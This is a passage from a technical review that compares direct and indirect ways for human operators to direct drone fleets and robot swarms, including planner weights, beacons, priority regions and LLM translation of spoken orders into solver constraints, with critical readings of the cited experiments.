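In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues (2007), people preferred adjustable weights but did worse with them on the stated goals. As Clare and colleagues describe it, six participants planned drone missions in advance, against targets with known values and risks. In some versions of the software, they could change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

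Judged on those two goals alone, the best plans came from a version without adjustable weights. Yet the participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control, which they found more intuitive, and they had more trust in its solutions. (Each search took 20 to 30 seconds and a whole plan could take 15 minutes, so they worked under much less time pressure than the participants on OPS-USERS.)

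Forest and colleagues replied that the participants were probably pursuing other goals as well. The participants confirmed in later discussions that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than time and value. In the drone example, an operator ordered to finish quickly might set the exposure weight to 1 because the flights look dangerous, and the planner would then choose A3 B1 C2. An experimenter who measured only time would record this plan as seven minutes too slow, but the operator would be satisfied with its eight fewer points of exposure.

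The reply is reasonable, but people can excuse almost any poor result after the fact. Participants who struggled with the weights might also have said that they cared about risk. The reply would be more convincing if participants had stated their risk tolerance before planning, so that the researchers could check whether adjustable weights brought the plans closer to it.

Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't settle whether operators should be able to adjust the weights. The instructions came from a commander, who may have had good reasons to accept the risk. In that case, adjustable weights help the operator replace the commander's priorities with their own. But the operator may have noticed a danger that the commander didn't know about.

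According to Clare and colleagues' summary, Cummings and Bruni let people rank the criteria of a resource-allocation tool and then adjust its solution by hand. These participants performed about as well as those with a more manual tool but needed significantly fewer steps. Thomer (2007) studied people steering an algorithm that routed military aircraft and concluded that they needed more information about the algorithm and its solutions to judge how far to trust it.

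### How experts get weights wrong

Even specialists with plenty of time make mistakes when they set weights. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores what the program does, much as an objective function scores an allocation. Designers often build the reward function as a weighted sum.

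*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at how researchers chose reward functions for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward function and then changed its weights or terms until the car's learned behaviour satisfied them. Of the ten publications the study examined closely, only one fully described the reward function and related settings. The other nine teams supplied the missing details when asked.

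Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing reward functions in a controlled study. They found that the experts overfitted, meaning they tuned a function to one particular set-up, which could make it a poor choice elsewhere. A weight that an operator tunes by trial and error for the drones' auction can have the same fault, because a central optimizer may choose a different plan with the same weight.

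The experts also tended to set each reward by judging how good one action was in one situation, but the learning program maximises the total reward over the whole task. Rewards that are sensible individually may therefore lead the program to a course of action that the designer did not want.

An operator who wants A on task 2 can make a similar mistake by choosing a weight based only on A's three possible flights. The planner minimises the total cost for all three drones, so it may not assign A to the task that costs A least. At an exposure weight of 1.5, task 1 costs A 8, task 2 costs 7.5 and task 3 costs 8. The lowest total at that weight is 20, for A3 B1 C2, so A flies to task 3.

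*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to check a reward function before relying on it, by measuring how well its ranking of possible behaviours matches a person's. A fleet planner could run a similar check by asking the operator to choose the better plan in each of a few pairs. Suppose the operator prefers A2 B1 C3 to both the fastest plan and the safest. The formula ranks A2 B1 C3 above the fastest plan only if the exposure weight is above 1, and above the safest only if the weight is below two-thirds. The software could then report that no weight fits both preferences and suggest a constraint instead.

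The measure can mislead the designer if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. That could easily happen when an operator has to compare plans in a hurry. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from tuning rewards by hand to learning them, with software inferring the weights. The problem was still an active research topic in October 2026, when *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) appeared.

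### Choosing from computed plans

Operators may not think in weights. Clare and colleagues cite work by Hanson and colleagues, who found that people planning drone routes thought less about numerical optimisation than about overall goals and tactical aims. The Adverb Palette lets users start from such aims. Its software computes a set of efficient paths for a robot, and the user then picks a trade-off between the adverbs quickly, stealthily and safely. The map highlights the path that fits best, so the user sees the result of each choice before the robot moves.

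Shaikh and Goodrich built three ways to express the trade-off: a palette, sliders and a prism. With the palette, the user mixes colours, as in their later work on replanning. The sliders always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others, which shows that priorities are relative. The prism is a triangle with an adverb at each corner, and every point inside it represents a mixture of the three. For comparison, a fourth version lets the user draw a path through waypoints and compare its score with those of the computed paths.

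The software matches a mixture to a path using the cosine measure described in the second section. For the three drones, this method reaches the plan that no weighted sum could select. Any mixture of speed and low exposure with between about 32 and 57 percent low exposure, including an even mixture, leads to A2 B3 C1. Each efficient plan has its own range of mixtures, except that the tied plans, A2 B1 C3 and A3 B2 C1, share one. The operator would have to look at the map to choose between those two.

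Twenty-four people, all but one of them university students, tested the four versions. They had to find the path that suited each written command, such as one for a path that was both quick and safe. Accuracy was at least 90 percent with the palette, the sliders and the prism, but significantly lower with waypoints, which also took the most time. Participants liked the palette best, followed by the sliders, and several disliked the prism because they could not tell where to click.

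The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is the cosine between the mixture the command called for and the one the participant chose. If the command called for a quick and safe path, a participant who left the default mixture of equal thirds unchanged would score 82 percent. The commands also stated the desired trade-off, so the test measured whether people could pass on a priority they had been given. Operators in the field have to decide on the priority themselves, and they may change it once they see what they have to give up for it.

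The poor result for waypoints does not show that direct control is worse in general, because participants who drew their own paths had to plan a route as well as choose a trade-off, while the software had already planned routes for everyone else. The test also involved only one robot and no tasks to divide.

A fleet would make the palette harder to use. The software has to find the efficient plans before the operator can choose among them, and with ten drones there may be many. The choice also becomes outdated as the drones fly. An even mixture selected A2 B3 C1 at take-off. After one minute on the original plan, A2 B3 C1 is no longer efficient, because it would take 17 more minutes, while A2 B1 C3 would take 16 with less exposure.

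## Experiments that compare direct and indirect control

No experiment published in 2026 or earlier appears to have compared direct reassignment with adjustable weights by having the same operators use both. Clare's experiment compared ways of setting goals, and Ramchurn's compared manual allocation with a planner that accepted locks. Several other studies compare more direct control with less direct control, but mostly for swarms or other tasks that differ from allocation in a drone fleet.

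The three-drone example shows how easily such an experiment could mislead. Suppose the operator wants the safest plan, A3 B1 C2. One change is enough to produce it, because any exposure weight above 0.875 will do. Assigning the drones directly means finding this plan among the six and then giving three commands, because every drone changes tasks. If the operator instead wants A on task 2, two direct commands will swap A and B, but no weight will put A there. If an experiment tested only one of these cases, the choice of case would determine whether retuning or direct assignment looked better. A fair test would give operators several kinds of intent, record each one beforehand and check the resulting plan against it.

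*Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) came closest to combining the two kinds of control. It compared three tools for matching missiles to missions, ranging from one in which people did the matching themselves to one in which they ranked the criteria and then adjusted the software's solution by hand. People using this last tool could change both the goals and the individual matches, but because the experiment compared whole tools, it can't separate the effect of ranking the criteria from that of the manual adjustments.

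No tool was clearly best across the measures. Cummings and Bruni concluded that the choice should depend on each tool's benefits and drawbacks, including its effects on workload and mission performance. Clare reports that ranking takes fewer steps, which counts in its favour, but Ramchurn's participants found that fewer steps do not always mean less work.

Recent studies provide more evidence about which methods people prefer than about which work better. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), one person and one robot shared the work of completing figures such as a tree. All but two participants preferred the version in which they could tell the robot which parts to do, and they cited a greater sense of control. Participants also did more of the work themselves in that version, averaging 8.7 activities instead of 7. In *Towards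 Natural Language Environment* (2026), many participants wanted to assign several robots' tasks themselves because they thought it would save time, while others preferred to leave routine work to the robots. Neither result shows that the preferred method produces better plans, and Forest's participants preferred a version that did not give them the best plans on the stated goals.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

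In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) compared two ways of directing simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. With selection, the operator draws a rectangle around particular robots and gives them a behaviour, such as stopping, spreading out or moving to a point, which stays with them wherever they go. With beacons, the operator marks a fixed place, a range and a behaviour, and every robot that comes within range switches to that behaviour.

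In a fleet, selection would resemble reassigning several vehicles by hand, and a beacon would resemble a standing rule for an area. Neither changes an objective function, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about retuning one.

Thirty-two people, mostly students, each used one of the two methods. After 25 minutes of training, they ran seven five-minute missions. The robots had to find people who appeared at random places and stay near them to collect information, which lost value while no robot was close enough. The table gives the averages for missions with 100 robots.

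| | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions from the operator | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour across the swarm | 428 | 1,027 |

Operators scored 24 percent higher with selection than with beacons. Beacon users gave fewer instructions, but each one affected three times as many robots, and the swarm changed behaviour more than twice as often. Many of these changes seem to have hurt performance. Beacon users whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), but there was no such pattern among selection users.

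This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring side effects. A robot that passes a beacon on its way elsewhere takes on a behaviour the operator may have meant for other robots. However, the 1,027 changes include those the operator wanted, and the experiment did not separate them from the unwanted ones. Weaker operators may also have tended to set wider beacons, which could explain the correlation.

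In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) report what appears to be the same experiment and add several programs for comparison. In the simplest, the robots wander at random, as they would if the operator gave no instructions. On the map without obstacles, wandering robots collected 64 percent of the available information, while participants collected 49 percent with selection and 38 percent with beacons. Participants would therefore have done better by giving no instructions. On the three most obstructed maps, neither method differed significantly from random wandering.

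A program designed for the mission did much better. It spread the robots out and sent up to ten of them to each person they found. On a cluttered map, it collected 60 percent of the information, against 36 percent for participants using selection. Kolling and colleagues withheld it from the participants to imitate a mission that the robots' designers had not anticipated. Whichever method they used, the participants had to turn the goal into movements themselves. An operator who changes a planner's weights doesn't have to do this, as long as the objective function already includes what the operator cares about.

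Papers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the results for larger swarms. On the two maps where swarm size varied, lines fitted to the scores give about 693 points for selection and 686 for beacons at 50 robots, and 571 and 466 at 200 robots. The 2013 paper concludes that selection scales better, while the 2012 paper suggests that well-trained operators might do better with beacons. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes beacons as becoming more advantageous in larger swarms because they need less influence from the operator.

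The scores don't support that summary, and they only weakly support the opposite. Kolling and colleagues found no significant interaction between the method and the number of robots, so the widening gap could be chance. The clearest difference was in whether users who gave more instructions scored higher. With 200 robots, the correlation was 0.79 for selection users but only 0.09 for beacon users. Direct control may therefore work well in a large swarm only if the operator has time to keep giving commands.

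Training probably matters too. Two people who had helped program the system also ran the missions, one with each method. Both scored well above the average participant on the open map, and the one using selection did better than the other in six of the seven missions. With one person per method, the gap could reflect their skill rather than the method.

### Moving the robots or moving the goal

A smaller experiment favoured indirect control. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019), small physical robots pushed an object across a floor. The user's tablet overlaid virtual copies of the object and robots on the camera image. When the user dragged the virtual object to a new place, the robots surrounded the real object and pushed it there. The user could also drag a virtual robot to move the real one, or drop the virtual robot on another object to reassign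 the real one.

Ten people who had never used the system each moved an object into a marked area twice. In one task, they could control only the robots, up to four of them. In the other, they could also set the goal. The median number of interactions was 52 with robot control alone and 1 when participants could also set the goal. They also reported a lower mental load when they had both options.

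Patel and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of control is beneficial, but their experiment had no version with only goal control, so it can't show that the option to move robots added anything. The median of 1 interaction in the combined version means that at least six of the ten users completed the task with a single interaction. They presumably did this by dragging the object to its destination, which means most users relied on goal control alone.

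A separate test shows more clearly when reassigning individual robots helps. Five robots had two objects to move, and four of them started on the first. The fifth could not move the second object alone, so that object stayed where it was. In ten trials, a person reassigned robots to the second object once the first had arrived, and the second then reached its destination. Patel and colleagues report that it would usually have been stranded without this help. However, they had deliberately kept the robots' software simple, and a planner that reassigned idle robots might not have needed a person.

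When the user moved one robot, the tablet system also froze the rest of that robot's team until the robot reached its new position. The pause kept the team coordinated, but a command to one robot interrupted the work of several, an effect similar to the miscoordination cost in Scerri's model.

Patel and colleagues attribute the difference from Kolling's results to the task. Robots that push an object are closely tied to it, so the user can concentrate on the object, whereas robots that search an area are scattered. The two indirect methods also differ in whether they express the user's goal, which may matter more. Dragging the object specified exactly what the user wanted to achieve, and the software already had a way to achieve it. A beacon only set how robots behaved in one place, and the operator still had to work out whether that would collect more information.

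The same distinction applies to a fleet operator. Raising the exposure weight can work well if the operator wants less exposure. If the operator is instead concerned about a medical team that the formula doesn't include, changing the weight is only a way to move drones, and probably a worse one than a direct command.

A follow-up, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), tested 14 pairs of operators in two arrangements: one where each partner could control both the goal and the robots, and one where each had only one kind of control. Completion times did not differ significantly. Splitting the controls also gave the partners fixed roles, so even a clear difference could have come from the division of labour.

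### Priority regions underground

Field teams have given operators both kinds of control in the same system, but without a controlled comparison of the two. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. One operator had an hour to find objects such as backpacks and mobile phones underground, using a team of ground robots and drones.

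The team started with direct control. In its first trial, in April 2019, operators could only place waypoints by hand. By the Tunnel Circuit that August, the robots could explore by themselves, but operators tended to prefer waypoints, which had been tested more. This preference was a disadvantage underground, because an operator can't direct a robot that is out of radio contact. The team found 11 of the 80 objects.

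At the Urban Circuit in February 2020, the robots mostly explored alone and returned to radio range to deliver what they had found. One robot travelled 1,337 metres and observed seven objects, mostly in this mode. The team found 15 of 80 objects, but this small improvement can't be credited to the change in control, because the site, robots, radios and mapping software had also changed.

After returning to share data, the autonomous robots often gathered near the entrance instead of going back to the area they had been exploring. In response, the team added an auction for allocating tasks, based on Choi's consensus method, and used it in its own cave trial in September 2020. If the operator ordered one robot home, another could immediately take over the tasks it released. The operator could also create a task at a chosen place and let the robots decide which of them would do it.

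The priority region was the tool closest to retuning. The operator drew a three-dimensional region on the map, and the software changed the reward and priority of the tasks inside it. A region could attract robots to a promising area or keep them out of a dangerous one, and it could apply to all robots or only some. Hudson and colleagues call it flexible and powerful but "difficult to use". They were working on simpler ways to do common things, such as assigning a task directly to a particular robot.

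The drone example shows why a region is an awkward way to assign a task. If the operator draws a region around task 2 and raises the reward there for all three drones, the plan doesn't change, because every allowed plan already includes task 2. (In the CSIRO system, where each robot does several tasks in turn, the region could still change their order.) If the region applies only to A, the central optimizer sends A to task 2 once the extra reward exceeds 3.25 points, and B and C change tasks as well. The operator has to find a large enough reward, whereas locking A to task 2 produces the same plan without one.

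CSIRO's engineers also found rewards hard to tune, so they added a separate priority setting. A higher priority outranks any difference in reward, so nobody has to guess a reward value like 3.25. However, this also rules out compromise. If A's priority for task 2 outranks everything else, A will go there however much time or exposure this adds, just as it would under a lock.

### One commander with a hundred vehicles

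DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger groups at US Army urban training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a system in which one swarm commander used a virtual reality display to direct drones and ground robots. The team's full fleet had 183 vehicles.

The commander could run all or part of a prepared mission plan and could also order individual tactics. One common tactic was to survey a building, with four drones looking at the sides and a fifth at the roof. The commander could name the vehicles or leave the choice to software called the dispatcher, which picked the nearest vehicles with the right equipment and no current task. The dispatcher therefore did not take a drone away from one building to survey another. This limits side effects, but the dispatcher may pass over a busy drone that would do the new job much better.

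Mission plans often started many building surveys at once, and some drones still blocked the routes of others. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another route, which used battery power and left less time for its task. An allocation could therefore look sensible on the operator's screen even when the drones could not carry it out on time.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports an estimate of the commander's workload, combining five components, during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the periods of overload lasted only a few minutes at a time.

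The evaluation tested only two commanders, both trained on the system, and did not test them with any other method of control. It is good evidence that one skilled person can run a swarm of this size, but does not show that ordering tactics works better than commanding vehicles one by one.

In an article from Oregon State University, Adams explains that commanders selected a play, meaning a prepared tactic, and made minor adjustments to it. They did not drive each vehicle, which would be impossible with so many. This suggests that commands to single vehicles were a small part of the job, but Adams describes the work without counting those commands. A count would also need careful interpretation, because a commander may name a vehicle to correct the dispatcher's choice or because the plan called for that vehicle from the start.

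### Results side by side

The table adds the Ramchurn and Clare experiments to the comparisons above. A dash marks a question that can't be answered from the results described here. Clare's count of forbidden strikes is the only number in the table that measures the operator's actions against a stated order.

| Comparison | Performance | Workload | Preserved intent | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
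| Cummings and Bruni: manual matching to ranked criteria | No tool best across the measures | Fewer steps with ranked criteria than with a more manual tool | – | – |
| Kolling and colleagues: selection or beacons | Selection 24% higher with 100 robots | 56 instructions with selection, 39 with beacons | – | More than twice as many changes of behaviour with beacons, some of them wanted |
| Patel and colleagues: robot control, with or without goal control | – | Median of 52 interactions without goal control, 1 with it | – | Moving one robot stopped its team |
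| Pairs of operators: both kinds of control, or one each | No significant difference in time | – | – | – |
| Hudson and colleagues: waypoints, then more autonomy | 11, then 15, of 80 objects, at different sites | Priority regions hard to use | Operators also wanted to assign tasks to particular robots | Autonomous robots gathered near the entrance |
| Adams and colleagues: tactics for a large swarm, no comparison group | Missions completed | Frequent short overloads | – | Drones blocked one another, according to Brown and Adams |
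| Ramchurn: manual allocation, or a planner with locks | No significant difference in targets found | Far fewer manual assignments, but no consistent drop in reported workload | Some participants disputed the planner's response to a correction | Unwanted reallocations, not counted |
| Clare: fixed or adjustable goals | No significant difference on the main mission measures | Fixed-goal group had to cancel strikes by hand | 3 of 10 people with one goal at a time struck a target too early, and nobody else did | Fixed planner kept proposing forbidden strikes |

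## Turning an operator's words and corrections into changes of plan

Operators who drag a drone, press a lock button or move a slider know which kind of change they are making. If they type or say "keep the drones away from the school", software has to interpret this as a command to move a drone, ban an area or change a weight. Some software also infers new weights from the changes operators make to its plans, without any instruction.

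### From a sentence to a new plan

Recent systems usually give the operator's sentence to a large language model and leave the allocation to an ordinary planner. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) explains that the work is divided this way because language models are good at translating what users want but should not be trusted with the optimisation, which a solver can do exactly.

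*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a supervisor's reports into schedule changes on a simulated building site. Suppose the supervisor reports that the worker who drills the walls will be an hour late. The language model looks up the task, chooses a type of change (here, a new starting time) and fills in the details (task 6, one hour later). Software then inserts the change into an integer program at a place reserved for it, and a solver computes the new schedule.

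The language model can choose from five types of change: the order of tasks, their duration, their starting time, the number of robots, and pairs of tasks that may not overlap. It cannot record a preference, so when the owner asks for the painting to be finished before the windows go in, the request becomes a strict rule. Based on the listed task durations, this rule raises the job's minimum length from 4.5 hours to 5. The owner might have dropped the request if told about the extra half hour.

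The solver does not change finished or ongoing tasks, and it penalises changes to later ones. But it gives the overall finishing time much more weight than these penalties, so it may still reassign many robots to save a little time.

### The form an instruction can take

Designers often decide in advance what an operator's instruction can become. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes a plan from four kinds of action: send robots to places, assemble a formation, disband it, or do nothing. These actions suit direct reassignment. An order about the school could move a robot that is there now, but none of the four actions can set a standing rule to keep other robots out later.

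In *FLEET* (2025), the language model instead produces a list of tasks and a score for how well each robot suits each task, and a solver then computes the schedule. An instruction that lowers a robot's score for a task makes that assignment less likely but doesn't forbid it.

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* also turns a person's words into costs. In its figure-building experiment, the language model gave each piece a multiplier of 0.01 if the person wanted the robot to place it, 100 if they wanted to place it themselves, and 1 if they had no preference. The software calculated the piece's cost by multiplying this number by factors such as the piece's distance from the person's hand, and the robot took the available piece with the lowest cost above zero.

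The language model was not allowed to use a multiplier of zero, which would have banned the robot from placing a piece. If someone said "I work on the tree", the robot could therefore still pick up a tree piece when nothing else was available. That hardly matters with a puzzle, but the same design would be dangerous for an order about a school.

The language model interpreted every request from the 14 participants correctly. Participants found the robot's choices clearer and more predictable than in a version that assigned pieces to both partners, although that version also stopped them from choosing their own pieces. The pieces were easy to identify by colour, shape and position, and the researchers expect more trouble with parts that look alike. If the model returned a number other than the three allowed, the software reset every multiplier to 1, which dropped the request. The software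 did not check whether an allowed number was applied to the wrong piece.

### A ban, a priority or a penalty

Other systems let the language model choose between strict rules and preferences. Suppose the school lies under drone B's route to task 2 in the original plan, A1 B2 C3. To write the operator's sentence into the planning problem, the model could ban the route. It could instead make avoiding the school the top priority, so that the chosen plan crosses it only if every allowed plan does. Or it could add a penalty, here 1, to the score for each flight over the school.

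| Form | Plan at first | If C's flight to task 2 takes a minute longer | If the operator also locks B to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A1 B3 C2 | A1 B3 C2 | No plan possible |
| Top priority | A1 B3 C2 | A1 B3 C2 | A1 B2 C3, over the school |
| Penalty of 1 | A1 B3 C2 | A1 B2 C3, over the school | A1 B2 C3, over the school |

All three forms give the same plan at first, so the operator can't tell them apart on the map, as with the devalued task near the medical team. With the ban, the lock on B produces a conflict that the software has to report, but with the other two forms B flies over the school.

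In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) tested how well language models make this distinction. Their 355 problems, about travel plans and nurses' shifts, mix requirements with preferences. In some problems, one preference strictly outranks another, as in the second row of the table. In others, as in the third row, each violated preference adds a weighted penalty to the plan.

In the ASTOR method, the language model writes the problem in a small formal language with separate places for requirements, preferences and priority levels. This produced the correct optimum in 88.5 percent of the problems, compared with 83.7 percent for models that wrote ordinary solver code in one step and 52.7 percent for models that answered without a solver. The much lower score without a solver supports leaving the optimisation to one.

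Some of the remaining errors are of a kind that would matter at the school. In the set with the most elaborate rankings, ASTOR got six of 75 problems wrong. In five of them, it added preferences and cost together and gave up preferences to save money. In the sixth, it gave the highest priority to the wishes ranked lowest in the request.

The nurse problems show that a phrase reveals little about the weight it replaces. Goel and colleagues replaced the original weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 with "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious", and did not show the models the numbers. The best methods found the optimal schedule in nine of 15 cases. "Far more serious" could mean a weight of 10 or 100, and that difference could determine whether a planner routes a drone over the school.

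The test also used deliberate cues, such as "must" for a requirement and words about wishes for a weak preference in the travel problems. "Keep the drones away from the school" has no such cue, distance or end time, so the software has to guess these or ask the operator. *LAPPI* (2025) uses a language model at this earlier stage to help users turn vague preferences into a problem that a solver can handle.

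### Errors that a good plan can hide

Choosing the right type of change may be easier for language models than getting its details right. Deng and colleagues tested six models on 500 messages, each containing between one and five changes. All six identified the types almost perfectly. GPT-4.1, the best of them, got every detail right more than 95 percent of the time, even in messages with five changes. Three of the others often fell below 40 percent on the longer messages, mostly because of errors in details such as durations and robot types.

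Newer models would probably do much better on this test. But the researchers built every message from the five types of change their system could represent, so they did not test what happens when an operator asks for something else. A model that has to fit an order about a school into one of those types might produce a valid change that has little to do with the order.

Checking the solver's answer doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 6,292 optimisation problems that 13 language models had written from descriptions in words. For some models, up to 31.1 percent of the problems with the correct optimal value still misrepresented the description. A model might write "at most two" where the description required exactly two, and the answer would still be correct if the best plan happened to use two.

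OptArgus is also the name of a tool, built from language models, that looks for these errors. It raised no false alarm on 85.3 percent of correct problems, against 48.3 percent for a simpler checker. But when Li and colleagues planted a single error, the tool's first diagnosis was exactly right about the type only 40.3 percent of the time. The tool could warn an operator that a translation may be wrong, but a person would still have to identify the error.

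Tuzov and colleagues checked robot-fleet plans from five set-ups of locally run language models. Between 70.0 and 87.3 percent of the responses passed, but the true error rates may be higher than this suggests because some checks were loose. In one case, the software checked which robots the plan used and how many destinations it had, but not whether they were the ones requested.

Their simulations with 20 robots produced some mistakes that an operator would recognise as side effects. In three of 13 runs, the saved plan sent an extra robot to pick up cargo already assigned to another. After the researchers added a rule that removes such duplicates, two missions that had previously stalled succeeded when repeated. They caution that these runs can't establish how much the rule helped, because other parts of the system also varied.

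### What the operator should confirm

The software may choose the wrong form or fill in the wrong details, so it makes sense to show the operator the result before any drone moves. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) requires the operator to confirm every plan. The operator sees a short summary and can open the model's reasoning and the code the drones will run. If the operator rejects the plan, the software treats the objection as a high-priority constraint and plans again.

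Ten operators tried the system and three other methods with three simulated drones. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the system cut completion time by about 64 percent and operators' reported workload by 43 percent. These figures are for the whole system, which also processed speech and marks on images, so they don't measure how many errors the confirmation step caught.

Ji and colleagues argue that running only code the operator has approved removes the risk of the language model introducing errors during execution, but an operator can still approve a plan that already contains one. A summary such as "drones will avoid the school" would be accurate at first for all three forms in the table, so it would not tell the operator which one they were approving. A better summary would state the form, the distance and the end time. For a penalty, it could also state that avoiding the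 school currently adds 0.75 to the score, and that B will fly over the school if that figure rises above 1.

Treating every objection as a constraint causes problems when the reason for the objection is temporary. Ji and colleagues give a sudden gust of wind as one reason for rejecting a plan. If the constraint remains after the gust has passed, it may keep restricting the planner without the operator knowing.

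Confirmation at the start also doesn't catch errors that arise later. In one of Tuzov's runs, the software reported "All agents arrived" while one requested robot was still at its starting point. A replan had removed that robot from the list, and the software checked only the remaining robots. In another session, the operator asked for a column and the language model wrote a plan for robots side by side. The plan passed the structural checks because they didn't compare the formation's shape with the request. Tuzov and colleagues recommend checking the final assignments, destinations and reports against the original command.

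### Learning weights from corrections

Software can also learn from what operators do to a plan. Inverse optimisation starts with the corrected plan and looks for weights that would have made the planner choose it. If *x*\* is the corrected plan and *S* is the score for weights *w*, with lower scores better, the basic condition is

*S*(*x*\*; *w*) ≤ *S*(*x*; *w*) for every allowed plan *x*.

Suppose that the operator changes A1 B2 C3, the fastest plan, to A3 B1 C2, the safest. Every exposure weight from 0.875 upwards satisfies the condition. Weights of 1 and 5 fit the correction equally well, but on another mission the planner would accept three extra minutes to save one point of exposure at a weight of 5 and not at a weight of 1. The software therefore needs another rule to choose the weight, such as making the smallest change to the current one.

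Sometimes no weight satisfies the condition. If the operator swaps A and B, the result is A2 B1 C3, one of the plans that no weighted sum selects. The software could use the closest weight, 0.875, at which A2 B1 C3 scores only 0.625 worse than the best plan. But the fastest and safest plans tie for first place at that weight, so a slight further change in it could give all three drones new tasks, even though the operator swapped only two.

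The software could instead treat only part of the correction as deliberate. The operator may have wanted A off task 1 and sent B there because a swap was the easiest fix. In that case, the new weight only has to take A off task 1, and any value above 0.875 does that. The swap doesn't show which interpretation is right, so the software would have to ask the operator.

A more serious problem arises when weights can explain the correction but the operator made it for an unrelated reason. Suppose the operator changed the plan to A3 B1 C2 because, that day, only A carried a camera suitable for task 3 and B carried the supplies for task 1. Inverse optimisation treats the correction as a preference and raises the exposure weight to at least 0.875. If it sets the weight to 1, the planner chooses A3 B1 C2 again on the next similar mission, when any drone could do any task. The flights then take 17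 minutes instead of 10 to avoid exposure that the operator never objected to.

The software would reduce this risk by waiting for the same correction on several missions, since one-off reasons are less likely to recur. It could also ask the operator whether the change is for this flight only. Either way, it should keep the correction in force as a lock, because the operator needs the camera at task 3 regardless of what the software learns.

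### RINAO

RINAO, an interface for directing search-and-rescue drones, asks searchers what interests them and infers weights from their answers. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, divide the map into cells and give each cell *g* a value:

*r*(*g*) = θ·Φ(*g*) + Δ·Ψ(*g*)

Φ describes how close the cell is to geographic features such as trails, roads and streams. Ψ describes how well it fits instructions the searcher has added, such as "Go north of the neighborhood". The software has to infer the weights θ and Δ. The searcher can also mark places to visit or avoid and name the features that matter most. A planner adds the resulting values to its own rewards.

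The method allows for mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that a searcher who marked a place to visit meant to avoid it, or the reverse. It doesn't allow for reasons that apply to only one place, so a searcher who marks a stretch of trail to avoid because another team has just covered it would tend to lower the value of trails elsewhere too. RINAO limits this effect by inferring its weights from only the current inputs at each update, so it also doesn't learn a searcher's habits over time.

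Ten public-safety experts used RINAO to plan a search for a missing backpacker in the mountains of Colorado. Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from examples of good behaviour, in this case routes the experts drew. The table shows how well each method's inferences matched the experts' own answers.

| Measure | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning | *p* |
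|---|---|---|---|
| Important features, in the expert's own words (best: 1) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Important features, ranked from a list (best: 1) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Choices between pairs of routes (best: 1) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Value given to the expert's best routes (best: 1) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Error in rating 21 places (best: 0) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

RINAO scored better on every measure, but only the first and last differences were statistically significant, and the first was tiny. The last also needs caution because Ray and colleagues divided each error by the method's own uncertainty estimate, so a method with a higher estimate gets a lower error for the same mistake. RINAO's clearer advantage is in effort, since it needed under 2 percent as many marked points and took 1.7 seconds to compute its weights, compared with 14 seconds.

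Neither method matched the experts closely, partly because the experts often mentioned peaks and ridges, which the software had no data on. The experts rated the interface as easy to use (73 out of 100, where 68 is about average) but reported low confidence in using it. One expert revised the inputs 17 times while learning how the software interpreted them. The test involved one scenario and no real flights, and it covered where a single drone should search, not how a fleet should divide tasks.

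An earlier version fed the operator's preferences into a complete search planner. In *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023) report that simulated drones guided by five rescuers' inputs found the missing person 18 percent more often than drones using current methods. The reward for finding the person has to exceed the value of any place the operator prefers. Otherwise the drone might keep visiting those places and ignore evidence that the person is somewhere else.

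That balance makes sense for hints about where to look, but RINAO handles prohibitions in a similar way. When a searcher draws a no-fly area, the software records a high-priority instruction to "Go outside" it and adds this as another term in the sum of rewards. The drone may still enter the area, depending on the other rewards and the planner. One route based on the inverse reinforcement learning weights crossed an expert's keep-out zone to follow a trail.

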